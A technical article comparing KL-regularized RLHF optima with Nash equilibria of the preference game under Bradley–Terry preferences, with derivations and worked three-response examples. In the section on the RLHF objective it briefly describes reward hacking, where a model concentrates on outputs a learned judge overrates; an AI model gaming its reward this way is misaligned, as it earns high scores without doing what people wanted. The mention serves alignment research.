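# Why KL-regularized Nash equilibria differ from KL-regularized RLHF optima under Bradley–Terry preferences

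## Bradley–Terry rewards, KL regularization and the preference game

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard family of methods for adjusting a language model to human judgments. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a numerical score, the reward, to many such choices, then train the language model to give responses with high reward. Nash learning from human feedback is a more recent alternative that doesn't use a reward. It sets up a game between two language models in which each does well when annotators prefer its responses, and the trained model is the equilibrium of that game. Both methods usually include a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

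A well-known reason RLHF and the Nash equilibrium approach can disagree is that human preferences may be cyclic, and no reward function can represent a cycle. A less familiar disagreement remains even when a Bradley–Terry reward describes the preferences perfectly. The two methods then generally arrive at different models under a KL penalty, although both would choose the highest-reward response without it.

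### Policies and the Bradley–Terry model

A policy π is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Language models produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Here we consider only whole responses to a fixed prompt, so π(y) is the probability of response y. The reference policy μ is a second distribution over the same responses, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train it to imitate example answers.

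P(y ≻ y') is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y'. A value of 0.7 may mean that 70% of annotators always prefer y, or that every annotator picks y 70% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this difference greatly affects whose values a model ends up with. It doesn't affect the mathematics below, which uses only the probability.

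The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a reward r(y) and sets

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an equivalent form in which every response has a positive strength p(y), and y beats y' with probability p(y)/(p(y) + p(y')). Setting p(y) = e^r(y) gives the logistic version. The Elo rating system in chess scores players in much the same way.

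The Bradley–Terry formula can also be derived from a model of annotator error. Suppose an annotator perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell shape), their difference follows the logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) includes a scale for the errors, and the logistic distribution has the same scale.

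Solving the formula for the rewards shows what kind of quantity they are:

r(y) − r(y') = log[ P(y ≻ y') / P(y' ≻ y) ].

Under Bradley–Terry, the difference between two responses' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that the first beats the second. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to an additive constant. For example, adding 10 to every reward changes no win probability. Multiplying every reward by 2 does change win probabilities, so the scale of the rewards is set by how consistently annotators choose.

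*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) illustrates this by dividing reward differences by a "temperature". If simulated annotators label a pair correctly 90% of the time at temperature 1, the odds are 9 to 1. At temperature 2 the log-odds halve, so the odds fall to 3 to 1 and the same annotators label the pair correctly only 75% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the second set of labels would give half the reward gap for the same pair. Comparisons alone can't separate annotator noise from differences in quality, because erratic annotators facing a large difference produce the same data as careful annotators facing a small one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating annotator precision requires a separate calibration reward.

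### Three responses

Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 6, 3 and 0, and the reference policy μ gives each probability 1/3. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the following win probabilities. The last column shows each response's win probability against a response drawn from μ, which is the average of the previous three columns.

| | against A | against B | against C | against μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
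| A (reward 6) | 50% | 95.3% | 99.75% | 81.7% |
| B (reward 3) | 4.7% | 50% | 95.3% | 50% |
| C (reward 0) | 0.25% | 4.7% | 50% | 18.3% |

A reward gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1, or a 95.3% win rate. A gap of 6 means odds of about 403 to 1, or a 99.8% win rate. Doubling the gap from 3 to 6 therefore multiplies the odds by about twenty but adds only 4.5 percentage points to the win rate, which can't exceed 100%.

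A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C by a larger margin than either of those. The rewards are also exact. The difference between the two training methods therefore cannot come from circular preferences or a badly fitted reward.

### The KL penalty and the RLHF optimum

Both methods measure departure from the reference policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/μ(y)), summing over all responses y.

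The log-ratio of y, log(π(y)/μ(y)), is positive if training has raised the probability of y and negative if training has lowered it. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise. The order of π and μ matters because the divergence stays finite if π merely drops a response that μ produces, but it is large if π favours a response that μ almost never produces, and infinite if μ never produces it. In the example, where μ is uniform over three responses, always answering A gives a divergence of log 3 ≈ 1.10, the largest possible. Splitting evenly between A and B gives log 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

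RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖μ),

where the expectation is over responses drawn from π and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The usual case for the penalty is that learned rewards contain mistakes. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with some protection against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, describe how this happens: a learned judge can agree with the true reward on typical outputs and still overrate a few rare ones, and hard optimization then concentrates on exactly those. With exact rewards that justification falls away. The penalty is still part of the objective, though, and it still shapes the answer.

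The optimum has a closed form, and getting there takes three steps. First write the objective as a single sum:

Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/μ(y))].

Then move the reward inside the logarithm, using r(y) = β·log e^(r(y)/β):

−β·Σ π(y)·log[ π(y) / (μ(y)·e^(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z = Σ μ(y)·e^(r(y)/β) be what it actually sums to, and define πᵦ(y) = μ(y)·e^(r(y)/β)/Z. The objective becomes

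β·log Z − β·KL(π‖πᵦ).

Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its best value, zero, exactly when π = πᵦ. So the unique RLHF optimum is the Gibbs tilt

πᵦ(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

With β = 3, the three exponential factors in the example are e², e¹ and e⁰, so the tilted policy chooses A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%. Its expected reward is 4.73 and its divergence from μ is 0.27, so its score after the penalty is about 3.93. The untrained model scores 3, and always answering A scores less than that, at 6 − 3 × 1.10 ≈ 2.70. At β = 1 the penalty is much weaker, and A's share rises to 95.0%.

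Taking logarithms of the tilt gives log(πᵦ(y)/μ(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z. The normalizer Z is the same for every response, so it cancels when two responses are compared, as Zeng and colleagues point out. The log-ratios of two responses therefore differ by exactly their reward difference divided by β, regardless of any other response. The additive constant in the rewards also cancels, while doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible for a real language model, so training algorithms only approximate this optimum.

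Halpern et al. and Dandapanthula et al. both multiply the KL penalty by 1/β, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.

### The preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the win probabilities themselves. Two players each choose a policy, π and π'. Each policy produces a response and an annotator picks one of the two. The first player's payoff is its chance of winning,

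P(π ≻ π') = the average of P(y ≻ y') over y drawn from π and y' drawn from π',

and the second player's payoff is 1 − P(π ≻ π'). The payoffs always add up to one, which makes this a constant-sum game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy while the other stays put. Because the players have identical roles, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every possible opponent.

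The preference game is attractive mainly because it applies to more kinds of preferences than a reward model does. If two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, no set of rewards fits these preferences, but the game still has an equilibrium, which mixes the three responses equally. The game is also well defined under Bradley–Terry preferences, the special case in which rewards exist.

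The regularized game charges both players for their distance from μ. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π') − τ·KL(π‖μ) + τ·KL(π'‖μ),

with τ > 0 as the strength of the penalty. Munos and colleagues offer two reasons for it. A preference model learned from data may be more accurate on the kind of responses the reference policy gives, and developers may need to stay near a policy they already know to be safe. Both reasons would sound familiar to anyone who uses RLHF.

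The last term, the opponent's penalty, raises the first player's payoff when the opponent moves away from the reference policy. Including it keeps the sum of the two payoffs at one. It cannot affect the first player's choice, because the first player has no control over π', so Halpern and colleagues leave it out and write each player's payoff as its win probability minus its own penalty.

Munos and colleagues prove that the regularized game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Against a fixed opponent, a player's payoff is linear in its own policy except for the KL term, which makes the payoff strictly concave, so there is only one best reply. In a constant-sum game, each equilibrium policy of one player is a best reply to each equilibrium policy of the other. If a player had two different equilibrium policies, both would be best replies to the same opponent policy, which is impossible. The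 roles are interchangeable, so both players have the same policy, the regularized equilibrium π*, and each wins half the time.

The coefficients β and τ are on different scales, because β weighs the KL penalty against reward and τ weighs it against win probability. Switching from the uniform reference policy to always answering A raises expected reward from 3 to 6, so the RLHF objective favors the switch when 1.10β is less than 3, or β is below about 2.7. Against an opponent who plays μ, the switch raises the win probability from 50% to 81.7%, which justifies the penalty only when τ is below about 0.29. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses τ for both coefficients, which is harmless as notation but could mislead someone into comparing the methods at equal τ.

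### Same preferences, same penalty

An example from Munos and colleagues suggests that the two solutions differ by more than units, so choosing β to match a given τ may not always reproduce the equilibrium. Three responses have rewards 0, log 9 and log 2, and the preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly. If any policy is allowed, always giving the second response is best by both expected reward and preference. If policies must instead give the first response exactly twice the probability of the second, the highest expected reward, 0.73, comes from giving the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third. Always giving the third response has an expected reward of only 0.69, but it beats that mixture with probability 50/99, and no allowed policy beats it.

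The margin is tiny, and the example uses a hard constraint. Munos and colleagues sketch a softer version, in which a strong KL penalty keeps the split between the first two responses near two to one, but that penalty applies to only one stage of a two-stage choice, whereas the regularized game penalizes the whole policy. The example therefore shows that reward and wins can conflict under exact Bradley–Terry preferences once something restricts the policy, but not how an ordinary KL penalty causes the conflict.

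In the running example, both methods use the same annotator choices, reference policy and form of penalty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that both solutions multiply the reference policy by an exponential. The policies differ because the exponent contains the response's reward in the RLHF optimum and its win probability against π* in the equilibrium. Unlike a reward, a win probability depends on the opponent's policy, and it barely grows once a response wins nearly every comparison, while the reward can keep rising without limit.

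## Why the equilibrium is not a Gibbs tilt of the reward

Under Bradley–Terry preferences, win probabilities usually don't rise linearly with reward. If they did, replacing the reward in the exponent with a win probability would only change the units, and for some β the Gibbs tilt of the reward would match the equilibrium exactly.

### The equilibrium condition

Hold the opponent's policy π' fixed. The other player then chooses π to maximize

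Σ π(y)·P(y ≻ π') − τ·KL(π‖μ).

This is the RLHF objective with P(y ≻ π') in place of r(y) and τ in place of β, so the same algebra turns it into

τ·log Z − τ·KL(π‖π̂), where π̂(y) = μ(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ)/Z

and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The best reply is therefore π̂, and any other policy scores worse by exactly τ times its KL divergence from π̂.

At the equilibrium both players use π*, so π* has to be the best reply to itself:

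π*(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

The unknown policy π* appears on both sides of the equation, because the right-hand side contains win probabilities against π*, which depend on how often π* gives each response. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the same condition in logits (log-probabilities up to an additive constant): the equilibrium's logit for each response equals the reference model's logit plus that response's win probability against the equilibrium divided by the KL coefficient. The Gibbs tilt has no such circularity. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, point out that recent theory of reward-based RLHF relies heavily on the tilt's explicit formula.

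Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 6, 3 and 0, the reference μ is uniform, and τ = 0.2. Repeated best replies then converge to the equilibrium. The best reply to μ gives A 80.2% of the time, B 16.5% and C 3.4%. The best reply to that policy gives A 85.4%, the next gives A 84.5%, and the sequence settles at 84.4% for A, 9.9% for B and 5.7% for C. Against this final policy, A wins 57.3% of comparisons, B 14.4% and C 3.5%. Using these win rates in the exponent of the best-reply formula gives the same policy again, which confirms that it is the equilibrium.

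No Gibbs tilt has these probabilities. The rewards are evenly spaced and the reference is uniform, so any tilt gives A over B the same odds as B over C. At the equilibrium, the odds of A over B are about 8.5 to 1, which would require β ≈ 1.4, while the odds of B over C are only 1.7 to 1, which would require β ≈ 5.5. The tilt with β ≈ 1.63 matches A's share of 84.4%, but it gives B 13.5% and C, the worst response, 2.1%, which is less than half of C's probability at the equilibrium.

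Although the two policies are different solutions, the difference matters little to a player in this instance. A player who used the β ≈ 1.63 tilt against the equilibrium would lose τ·KL ≈ 0.004 of penalized payoff, equivalent to less than half a percentage point of win rate.

### Existence and uniqueness

The best-reply formula maps policies continuously to policies. With finitely many responses, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that the formula leaves at least one policy unchanged. Strict concavity already rules out a second equilibrium, but the fixed-point condition also gives a short proof of uniqueness.

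Suppose p and q both satisfy it. Take the logarithm of each equation and subtract. The reference policy cancels, leaving

τ·[log p(y) − log q(y)] = P(y ≻ p) − P(y ≻ q) + c,

where c comes from the two normalizers and is the same for every y. Now multiply both sides by p(y) − q(y) and sum over responses. The constant disappears because p and q each sum to one. The left side becomes

τ·[KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)],

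the symmetrized KL divergence times τ. The right side becomes

P(p ≻ p) − P(p ≻ q) − P(q ≻ p) + P(q ≻ q) = ½ − 1 + ½ = 0.

A KL divergence is never negative, so both must be zero, and p = q.

Munos and colleagues derive the same cancellation from a more general monotonicity theorem for games, and *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) uses it for networks of many players with an entropy penalty. The proof uses only one fact about preferences, that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to one. It therefore works for cyclic preferences as well as for Bradley–Terry, and it does not imply that π* is a tilt of the reward.

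### Quantal response equilibrium

Game theorists studied this kind of equilibrium long before anyone used it to train language models. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, used it to describe how people play games in laboratory experiments. Their players choose better options more often, but not always the best one, and expect the other players to do the same. A quantal response equilibrium is a fixed point of these responses.

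The exponential comes from the logit version, which *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) describes as an equilibrium in which Gumbel noise perturbs the payoffs. A player who adds independent Gumbel noise of scale τ to every option's expected payoff, and then picks the largest total, chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ). *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) explains that in a two-player zero-sum game, the logit equilibrium is also the ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game with an entropy bonus for each player. A KL penalty toward a uniform reference is an entropy bonus plus a constant, so the two formulations coincide in the running example. A non-uniform reference adds τ·log μ(y) to the payoff of y. Horwitz and colleagues therefore call the regularized equilibrium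 the game's unique quantal response equilibrium.

The noise is only an interpretation here. The trained model randomizes because developers chose a penalty that favors staying near μ, not because of errors in estimating payoffs. But the interpretation helps compare the game with RLHF, since the Gibbs tilt is also a logit choice. A chooser who adds Gumbel noise of scale β to r(y) + β·log μ(y) picks each response with exactly its probability under the RLHF optimum. In the game, a win probability replaces r(y), so the noise is added after the logistic function has compressed the rewards.

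### Changing the payoff

We can test whether the game or the payoff causes the disagreement by keeping the game and changing the payoff. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study games in which a player receives Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) for some function Ψ. The usual preference game has Ψ(t) = t. They credit the idea of transforming preferences this way to Azar and colleagues, who optimized a single policy without setting up a game.

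Shi and colleagues analyze the game without the KL penalty, where the choice of Ψ hardly matters. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. They prove that the unpenalized game always selects a Condorcet winner, when one exists, if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(½) for every t above ½ and strictly less for every t below it. Ψ needn't be increasing. A payoff of 1 for the majority's choice, ½ for a tie and 0 for the minority's choice would satisfy the condition. Under Bradley–Terry the highest-reward response is the Condorcet winner, so all these games select it.

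A KL penalty makes the sizes of the payoffs matter, because a player now weighs each gain against the cost of moving away from μ. Consider the log-odds payoff, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)). Shi and colleagues note that it recovers the standard RLHF objective under Bradley–Terry, where it equals r(y) − r(y'). With both players' penalties included, the first player's payoff is

[E_π r − τ·KL(π‖μ)] − [E_π' r − τ·KL(π'‖μ)],

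where E_π r is the expected reward under π. This is the first player's RLHF score minus the second player's. Neither player can affect the other's score, so each maximizes its own, and the Gibbs tilt with β = τ is the best reply to every opponent. It is still formally a game, but the players no longer have any reason to look at each other.

Win probabilities don't separate into one term for each response, so the gain from switching to a better response depends on the opponent's response. The table lists this gain for each opponent response in the running example.

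| Switch | Payoff | Opponent gives A | Opponent gives B | Opponent gives C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | log-odds | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B to A | win probability | 45.3 points | 45.3 points | 4.5 points |
| C to B | log-odds | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C to B | win probability | 4.5 points | 45.3 points | 45.3 points |

Replacing one response with another changes the log-odds of winning by the same amount whatever the opponent's response, but the change in win probability depends on that response. Replacing B with A raises the win probability ten times more against A than against C, because B already beats C nearly every time. The average gain in win probability therefore depends on the opponent's mixture of responses, which at equilibrium is π*.

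So the equilibrium differs from the RLHF optimum because the preference game's payoff is a win probability, while Bradley–Terry makes the log-odds linear in reward. Using a game doesn't by itself create the difference. Lee and colleagues allow for other choice models, including a linear one in which P equals ½ plus a score for the pair. If that score were the difference between two rewards, kept small enough for P to stay between 0 and 1, the ordinary preference game's payoff would separate into one term for each response, and its equilibrium would be the Gibbs tilt, again with β = τ.

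The KL penalty also changes which policies games of this kind can have as equilibria. Shi and colleagues consider a "preference-matching" policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to e^r(y). Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses the same expression for an annotator who picks one response from a longer list, so this policy would give each response as often as annotators would choose it. Shi and colleagues prove that, in games without a penalty, no smooth Ψ makes this policy the unique equilibrium for all rewards. With a KL penalty, τ = 1 and a uniform reference, the log-odds game does have this policy as its equilibrium. For a real language model, a uniform distribution over all possible responses would be mostly gibberish, so this example is more useful for showing the theorem's scope than as a practical proposal.

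### The exact condition for agreement

Compare the log-ratios of the two solutions. For the Gibbs tilt,

log(πᵦ(y)/μ(y)) = r(y)/β + constant,

and for the equilibrium,

log(π*(y)/μ(y)) = P(y ≻ π*)/τ + constant.

If the policies are the same, the right-hand sides are equal for every response that μ can produce, so P(y ≻ π*) = (τ/β)·r(y) + constant. Conversely, if P(y ≻ π*) = k·r(y) + constant on those responses, the equilibrium condition gives a Gibbs tilt with β = τ/k. The slope k is positive whenever the rewards differ, because a higher reward means a higher win probability. If all rewards are equal, both policies equal μ.

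The equilibrium is therefore a Gibbs tilt for some β if and only if P(y ≻ π*) is an affine function of r(y) on the support of the reference policy. Responses outside the support don't matter because the Gibbs tilt only reweights responses the base model can already give, as Kang observes, and so does the equilibrium.

The equilibrium condition also shows that, among payoffs for which Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) is constant, so that the uniqueness proof still applies, the log-odds is essentially the only one that agrees with RLHF for all rewards and reference policies. Let h(d) be the payoff to a response whose reward exceeds the opponent's by d. Any policy that gives every response positive probability is the equilibrium for some reference policy, obtained by dividing the policy by the exponential in the equilibrium condition and normalizing. If equilibria were Gibbs tilts for every reference policy,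 the average payoff would therefore have to be affine in reward against every such policy, including policies that give one response almost all the probability. If that response has reward 0 and two others have rewards s and t, the points of h at 0, s and t must then lie on one line. Since s and t are arbitrary, h is affine, and Ψ is the log-odds up to a positive multiple and an added constant.

### Two reward values, and three

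With two responses the condition holds automatically, because a line passes through any two points. Let the first response have the higher reward, by Δ, and let the opponent give it with probability p. Its advantage in win probability over the second response is

[p·½ + (1 − p)·σ(Δ)] − [p·(1 − σ(Δ)) + (1 − p)·½] = σ(Δ) − ½.

The opponent's p has dropped out, so the equilibrium raises the log-odds of the better response, relative to the reference, by (σ(Δ) − ½)/τ, while RLHF raises them by Δ/β. The two solutions differ only in temperature and are identical when β = τΔ/(σ(Δ) − ½). This β depends on Δ, so it generally differs between prompts. The same holds for any number of responses if their rewards take only two distinct values.

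A toy comparison with one good answer and one bad answer can't reveal the disagreement, then. Three distinct reward values can. Let the gap from the top to the middle response be u, and from the middle to the bottom v. Write s(d) for σ(d) − ½. Working out the averages as before gives, for any opponent π,

P(top ≻ π) − P(middle ≻ π) = s(u) − κ·π(bottom)

P(middle ≻ π) − P(bottom ≻ π) = s(v) − κ·π(top),

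with κ = s(u) + s(v) − s(u + v). The number κ is positive because the logistic curve flattens as gaps grow. It measures how far win probabilities are from adding up the way rewards do, and if it were zero the opponent would drop out again.

The two methods agree only if the first difference divided by u equals the second divided by v. In the running example u = v = 3, so the condition reduces to π*(A) = π*(C). With a uniform reference, the equilibrium always makes A more likely than C, so no choice of τ and β makes the two methods agree on this example.

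Uneven reward gaps allow an exception. Munos and colleagues' example has rewards log 9, log 2 and 0, for which s(u) ≈ 0.318, s(v) ≈ 0.167 and κ ≈ 0.085. With a uniform reference, a Gibbs tilt gives the three responses probabilities in the ratio 9^(1/β) : 2^(1/β) : 1. Substituting these into the condition gives an equation whose only solution is β ≈ 10.1. Each unit of reward then adds about 0.195 to the win probability, so τ ≈ 0.195 × 10.1 ≈ 1.96. At that setting both methods choose the responses 37.5%, 32.3% and 30.2% of the time, which is close to uniform because the penalty is so strong. At τ = 0.2, no single β reproduces the equilibrium, because matching the odds between the top two responses would take β ≈ 0.97 and matching the bottom two would take β ≈ 1.34.

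This example is typical of three reward values. Substituting a Gibbs tilt into the condition always produces a sum of three exponentials in 1/β. Because the logistic curve flattens, their coefficients change sign exactly once, so the sum has exactly one zero. That zero may fall where 1/β is zero or negative, which corresponds to no usable penalty, so for fixed rewards and a fixed reference there is at most one τ at which the methods agree. Each additional reward value adds another equation, but τ is still the only adjustable number. A language model has a vast number of possible responses with many different rewards, so exact agreement is very unlikely. Approximate agreement is much more likely when the rewards are close together, since the logistic curve is almost straight near zero.

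The RLHF optimum and the Nash equilibrium π* both give higher log-ratios to responses with higher rewards, and equal log-ratios to responses with equal rewards. This holds for the equilibrium because σ(r(y) − r(y')) increases with r(y) for every y', so P(y ≻ π*) does too, whatever π* is. The ranking of log-ratios therefore can't distinguish the two methods, but the spacing can. Differences in log-ratio are proportional to differences in reward under RLHF, and to differences in win probability against π* at the Nash equilibrium.

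## How the opposing policy changes the odds between responses

The equilibrium of the preference game differs from the Gibbs tilt for two reasons. Win probability flattens out as reward grows, and the opponent is the trained policy itself, so it changes as the policy is trained. We can see how much each contributes by keeping win probability as the payoff but fixing the opponent in advance.

### A fixed opponent

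Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, study this problem. The trained policy faces one unchanging opponent ν, and the objective is to maximize

P(π ≻ ν) − τ·KL(π‖μ).

They call their method identity preference optimization (IPO), because the win probability enters the objective untransformed. The opponent ν is the policy that wrote the responses annotators compared, which may or may not be the reference policy. (Their paper uses the letter μ for this policy.) *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as RLHF with the win probability against the reference policy as its reward. The solution, the fixed-opponent optimum, is the best reply to ν:

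π(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(P(y ≻ ν)/τ).

This condition looks almost the same as the equilibrium condition, except that everything on its right-hand side is known before training starts. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that fixing one player's policy in the regularized game leaves the other player with IPO's objective.

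Here are the three policies in the running example, with τ = 0.2 and the uniform reference as the fixed opponent.

| Policy | Log-ratio of y, up to a constant | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs tilt, β ≈ 1.89 | r(y)/β | 80.2% | 16.5% | 3.4% |
| Fixed-opponent optimum | P(y ≻ μ)/τ | 80.2% | 16.5% | 3.4% |
| Equilibrium | P(y ≻ π*)/τ | 84.4% | 9.9% | 5.7% |

The first two rows show the same policy. Against μ, the responses win 81.7%, 50% and 18.3% of the time. These win rates are evenly spaced, as are the rewards. In this example, RLHF and the equilibrium differ only because the equilibrium's opponent changes instead of staying fixed at μ.

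That is a coincidence of the numbers. The rewards are evenly spaced and the opponent gives A and C equally often, so the logistic curve shrinks the gap between A and B as much as the gap between B and C. If B's reward rises from 3 to 5, the symmetry disappears. Matching the fixed-opponent optimum's odds would then take β ≈ 1.29 for A over B but β ≈ 2.39 for B over C, so the flattening alone rules out a Gibbs tilt. At the equilibrium, the moving opponent adds to this mismatch, and the two values become 0.91 and 3.02.

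The opponent matters only because win probability isn't linear in reward. With a log-odds payoff, the opponent drops out of both the game and IPO, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove for IPO.

### Why the choice of comparisons matters

IPO's training loss gives another view of the same effect. Annotators compare pairs of responses drawn from ν. For each pair, the loss is the squared difference between 1/(2τ) and the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. If y beats z with probability P(y ≻ z), the target for the gap between them is +1/(2τ) that often and −1/(2τ) otherwise, so the average target is

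(P(y ≻ z) − ½)/τ.

At τ = 0.2, the average targets are 2.26 for A over B, 2.26 for B over C, and 2.49 for A over C. No policy can meet all three, because gaps in log-ratio add up and meeting the first two would put A ahead of C by 4.53. With equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, the least-squares fit is 1.58, 1.58 and 3.17, which is the fixed-opponent optimum in the table.

Rewards don't have this problem, because the log-odds of A over C are the sum of the other two. A method that fits exact Bradley–Terry log-odds can use any mixture of pairs that connects all the responses and get the same answer. With IPO, the mixture of pairs determines the compromise. If most comparisons involve A, for example, the fit stays close to the targets for A over B and A over C, which differ by only 0.22, and B ends up barely ahead of C. The online version of IPO draws its pairs from the policy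 being trained, so the opponent changes during training instead of staying fixed.

### The odds between two responses

At the equilibrium, take the condition for response y, divide by the condition for response z, and take logarithms. The normalizer cancels, leaving

log[π*(y)/π*(z)] − log[μ(y)/μ(z)] = (1/τ)·Σ π*(w)·[P(y ≻ w) − P(z ≻ w)],

where the sum runs over every response w. The left-hand side is the shift in log-odds that training produces. The bracket is y's advantage over z when the opponent gives w, and the equilibrium weights each advantage by how often it gives w itself. For the fixed-opponent optimum, ν(w) replaces π*(w). For the Gibbs tilt the whole right-hand side is (r(y) − r(z))/β, and no third response appears in it.

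The next table gives the best reply to each of several opponents, computed from the formula with τ = 0.2 and the uniform reference.

| Opponent | Odds of A over B | Odds of B over C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always C | 1.25 | 9.61 | 53.1% | 42.4% | 4.4% |
| always B | 9.61 | 9.61 | 89.7% | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| uniform reference | 4.87 | 4.87 | 80.2% | 16.5% | 3.4% |
| always A | 9.61 | 1.25 | 84.2% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
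| equilibrium | 8.55 | 1.72 | 84.4% | 9.9% | 5.7% |

Good responses have similar win rates against a weak opponent. A and B both beat C almost every time, so for a policy trained only to beat C, favoring A over B raises the win rate too little to justify much of an increase in the KL penalty. Weaker responses likewise have similar win rates when the opponent is strong. Against A, B's win rate is only 4.5 percentage points higher than C's. If the opponent always gave a response with reward 9, the odds of B over C would be only 1.01 to 1.

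The slope of the logistic curve explains both cases. Win probability rises with reward at a rate of P(1 − P), where P is the current win probability. The rate is 0.25 when a response wins half the time, about 0.05 when it wins 95% of the time, and about 0.0025 at 99.75%. It is just as low for a response that almost always loses. A policy trained on win probability therefore separates responses most sharply when their rewards are near the opponent's.

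At the equilibrium, the opponent gives A 84.4% of the time, so the result is close to the row for an opponent that always gives A. The shift in log-odds for B over C is a weighted average of 0.22 from comparisons with A and 2.26 from comparisons with B or C: 0.844 × 0.22 + 0.156 × 2.26 ≈ 0.54, or odds of 1.7 to 1. Training raises A's probability, which then removes most of the reason to prefer B to C. C, the worst response, is more likely than under the fixed-opponent optimum, although A is more likely too.

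*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves more general results about how the opponent affects IPO. Under Bradley–Terry, responses with higher rewards get higher log-ratios whatever the opponent, but there is no such guarantee for other preferences, even with a uniform reference. For any opponent chosen before the preferences are known, some preferences have a Condorcet winner that IPO doesn't make the most probable response.

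They also give a condition under which a stronger opponent must widen the gap between two responses. List the better response's advantage over the worse one against each possible opponent response, from the best opponent response to the worst. If the average of the first few entries is never below the average of the whole list, and the two responses don't have identical win probabilities, then moving the opponent toward higher-ranked responses widens the gap. ("Toward" has a precise meaning here: the change in probability must never be larger for a lower-ranked response than for a higher-ranked one.)

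For A over B, the list is 45.3, 45.3 and 4.5 points, which meets the condition. Replacing the uniform opponent with the equilibrium policy widens this gap, raising the odds from 4.87 to 8.55. For B over C, at the bottom of the ranking, the list is 4.5, 45.3 and 45.3, which fails the condition, and the gap narrows. Chen and colleagues argue that the condition typically holds among the best responses when a prompt has a few good ones and a long tail of bad ones, which seems a fair description of language models. They warn that a stronger opponent sharpens distinctions at the top of the ranking and reduces diversity there.

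### Luce's choice axiom

The odds formula implies that the equilibrium violates Luce's choice axiom, a rule of probabilistic choice also called independence of irrelevant alternatives. As Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) state it in *RLHF and IIA*, the axiom requires that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two options not depend on which other options are available. For example, someone who picks soup twice as often as salad should still do so when the menu also offers pasta, however often they pick the pasta.

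An annotator who picks each response y from a longer list with probability proportional to e^r(y) satisfies the axiom, because the ratio of two responses' probabilities depends only on their own rewards. The Gibbs tilt also satisfies it if removing a response from the reference policy doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others.

If A is unavailable in the running example, the reference gives B and C probability 1/2 each. The next table shows the odds of B over C with and without A. The Gibbs tilt in the table uses β = 1.74, which gives it the same KL divergence from μ as the equilibrium when all three responses are available.

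| Policy | A available | A unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs tilt, β = 1.74 | 5.6 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |
| Best reply to an opponent that gives A, B and C equally in both cases | 4.9 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| Best reply to the reference, which also loses A | 4.9 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| Equilibrium, τ = 0.2 | 1.7 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |

The annotators follow Bradley–Terry exactly and prefer B to C 95.3% of the time, whether or not A is available. At the equilibrium, B accounts for 90.6% of responses when only B and C are available, but only 63% of the responses that aren't A when A is available too.

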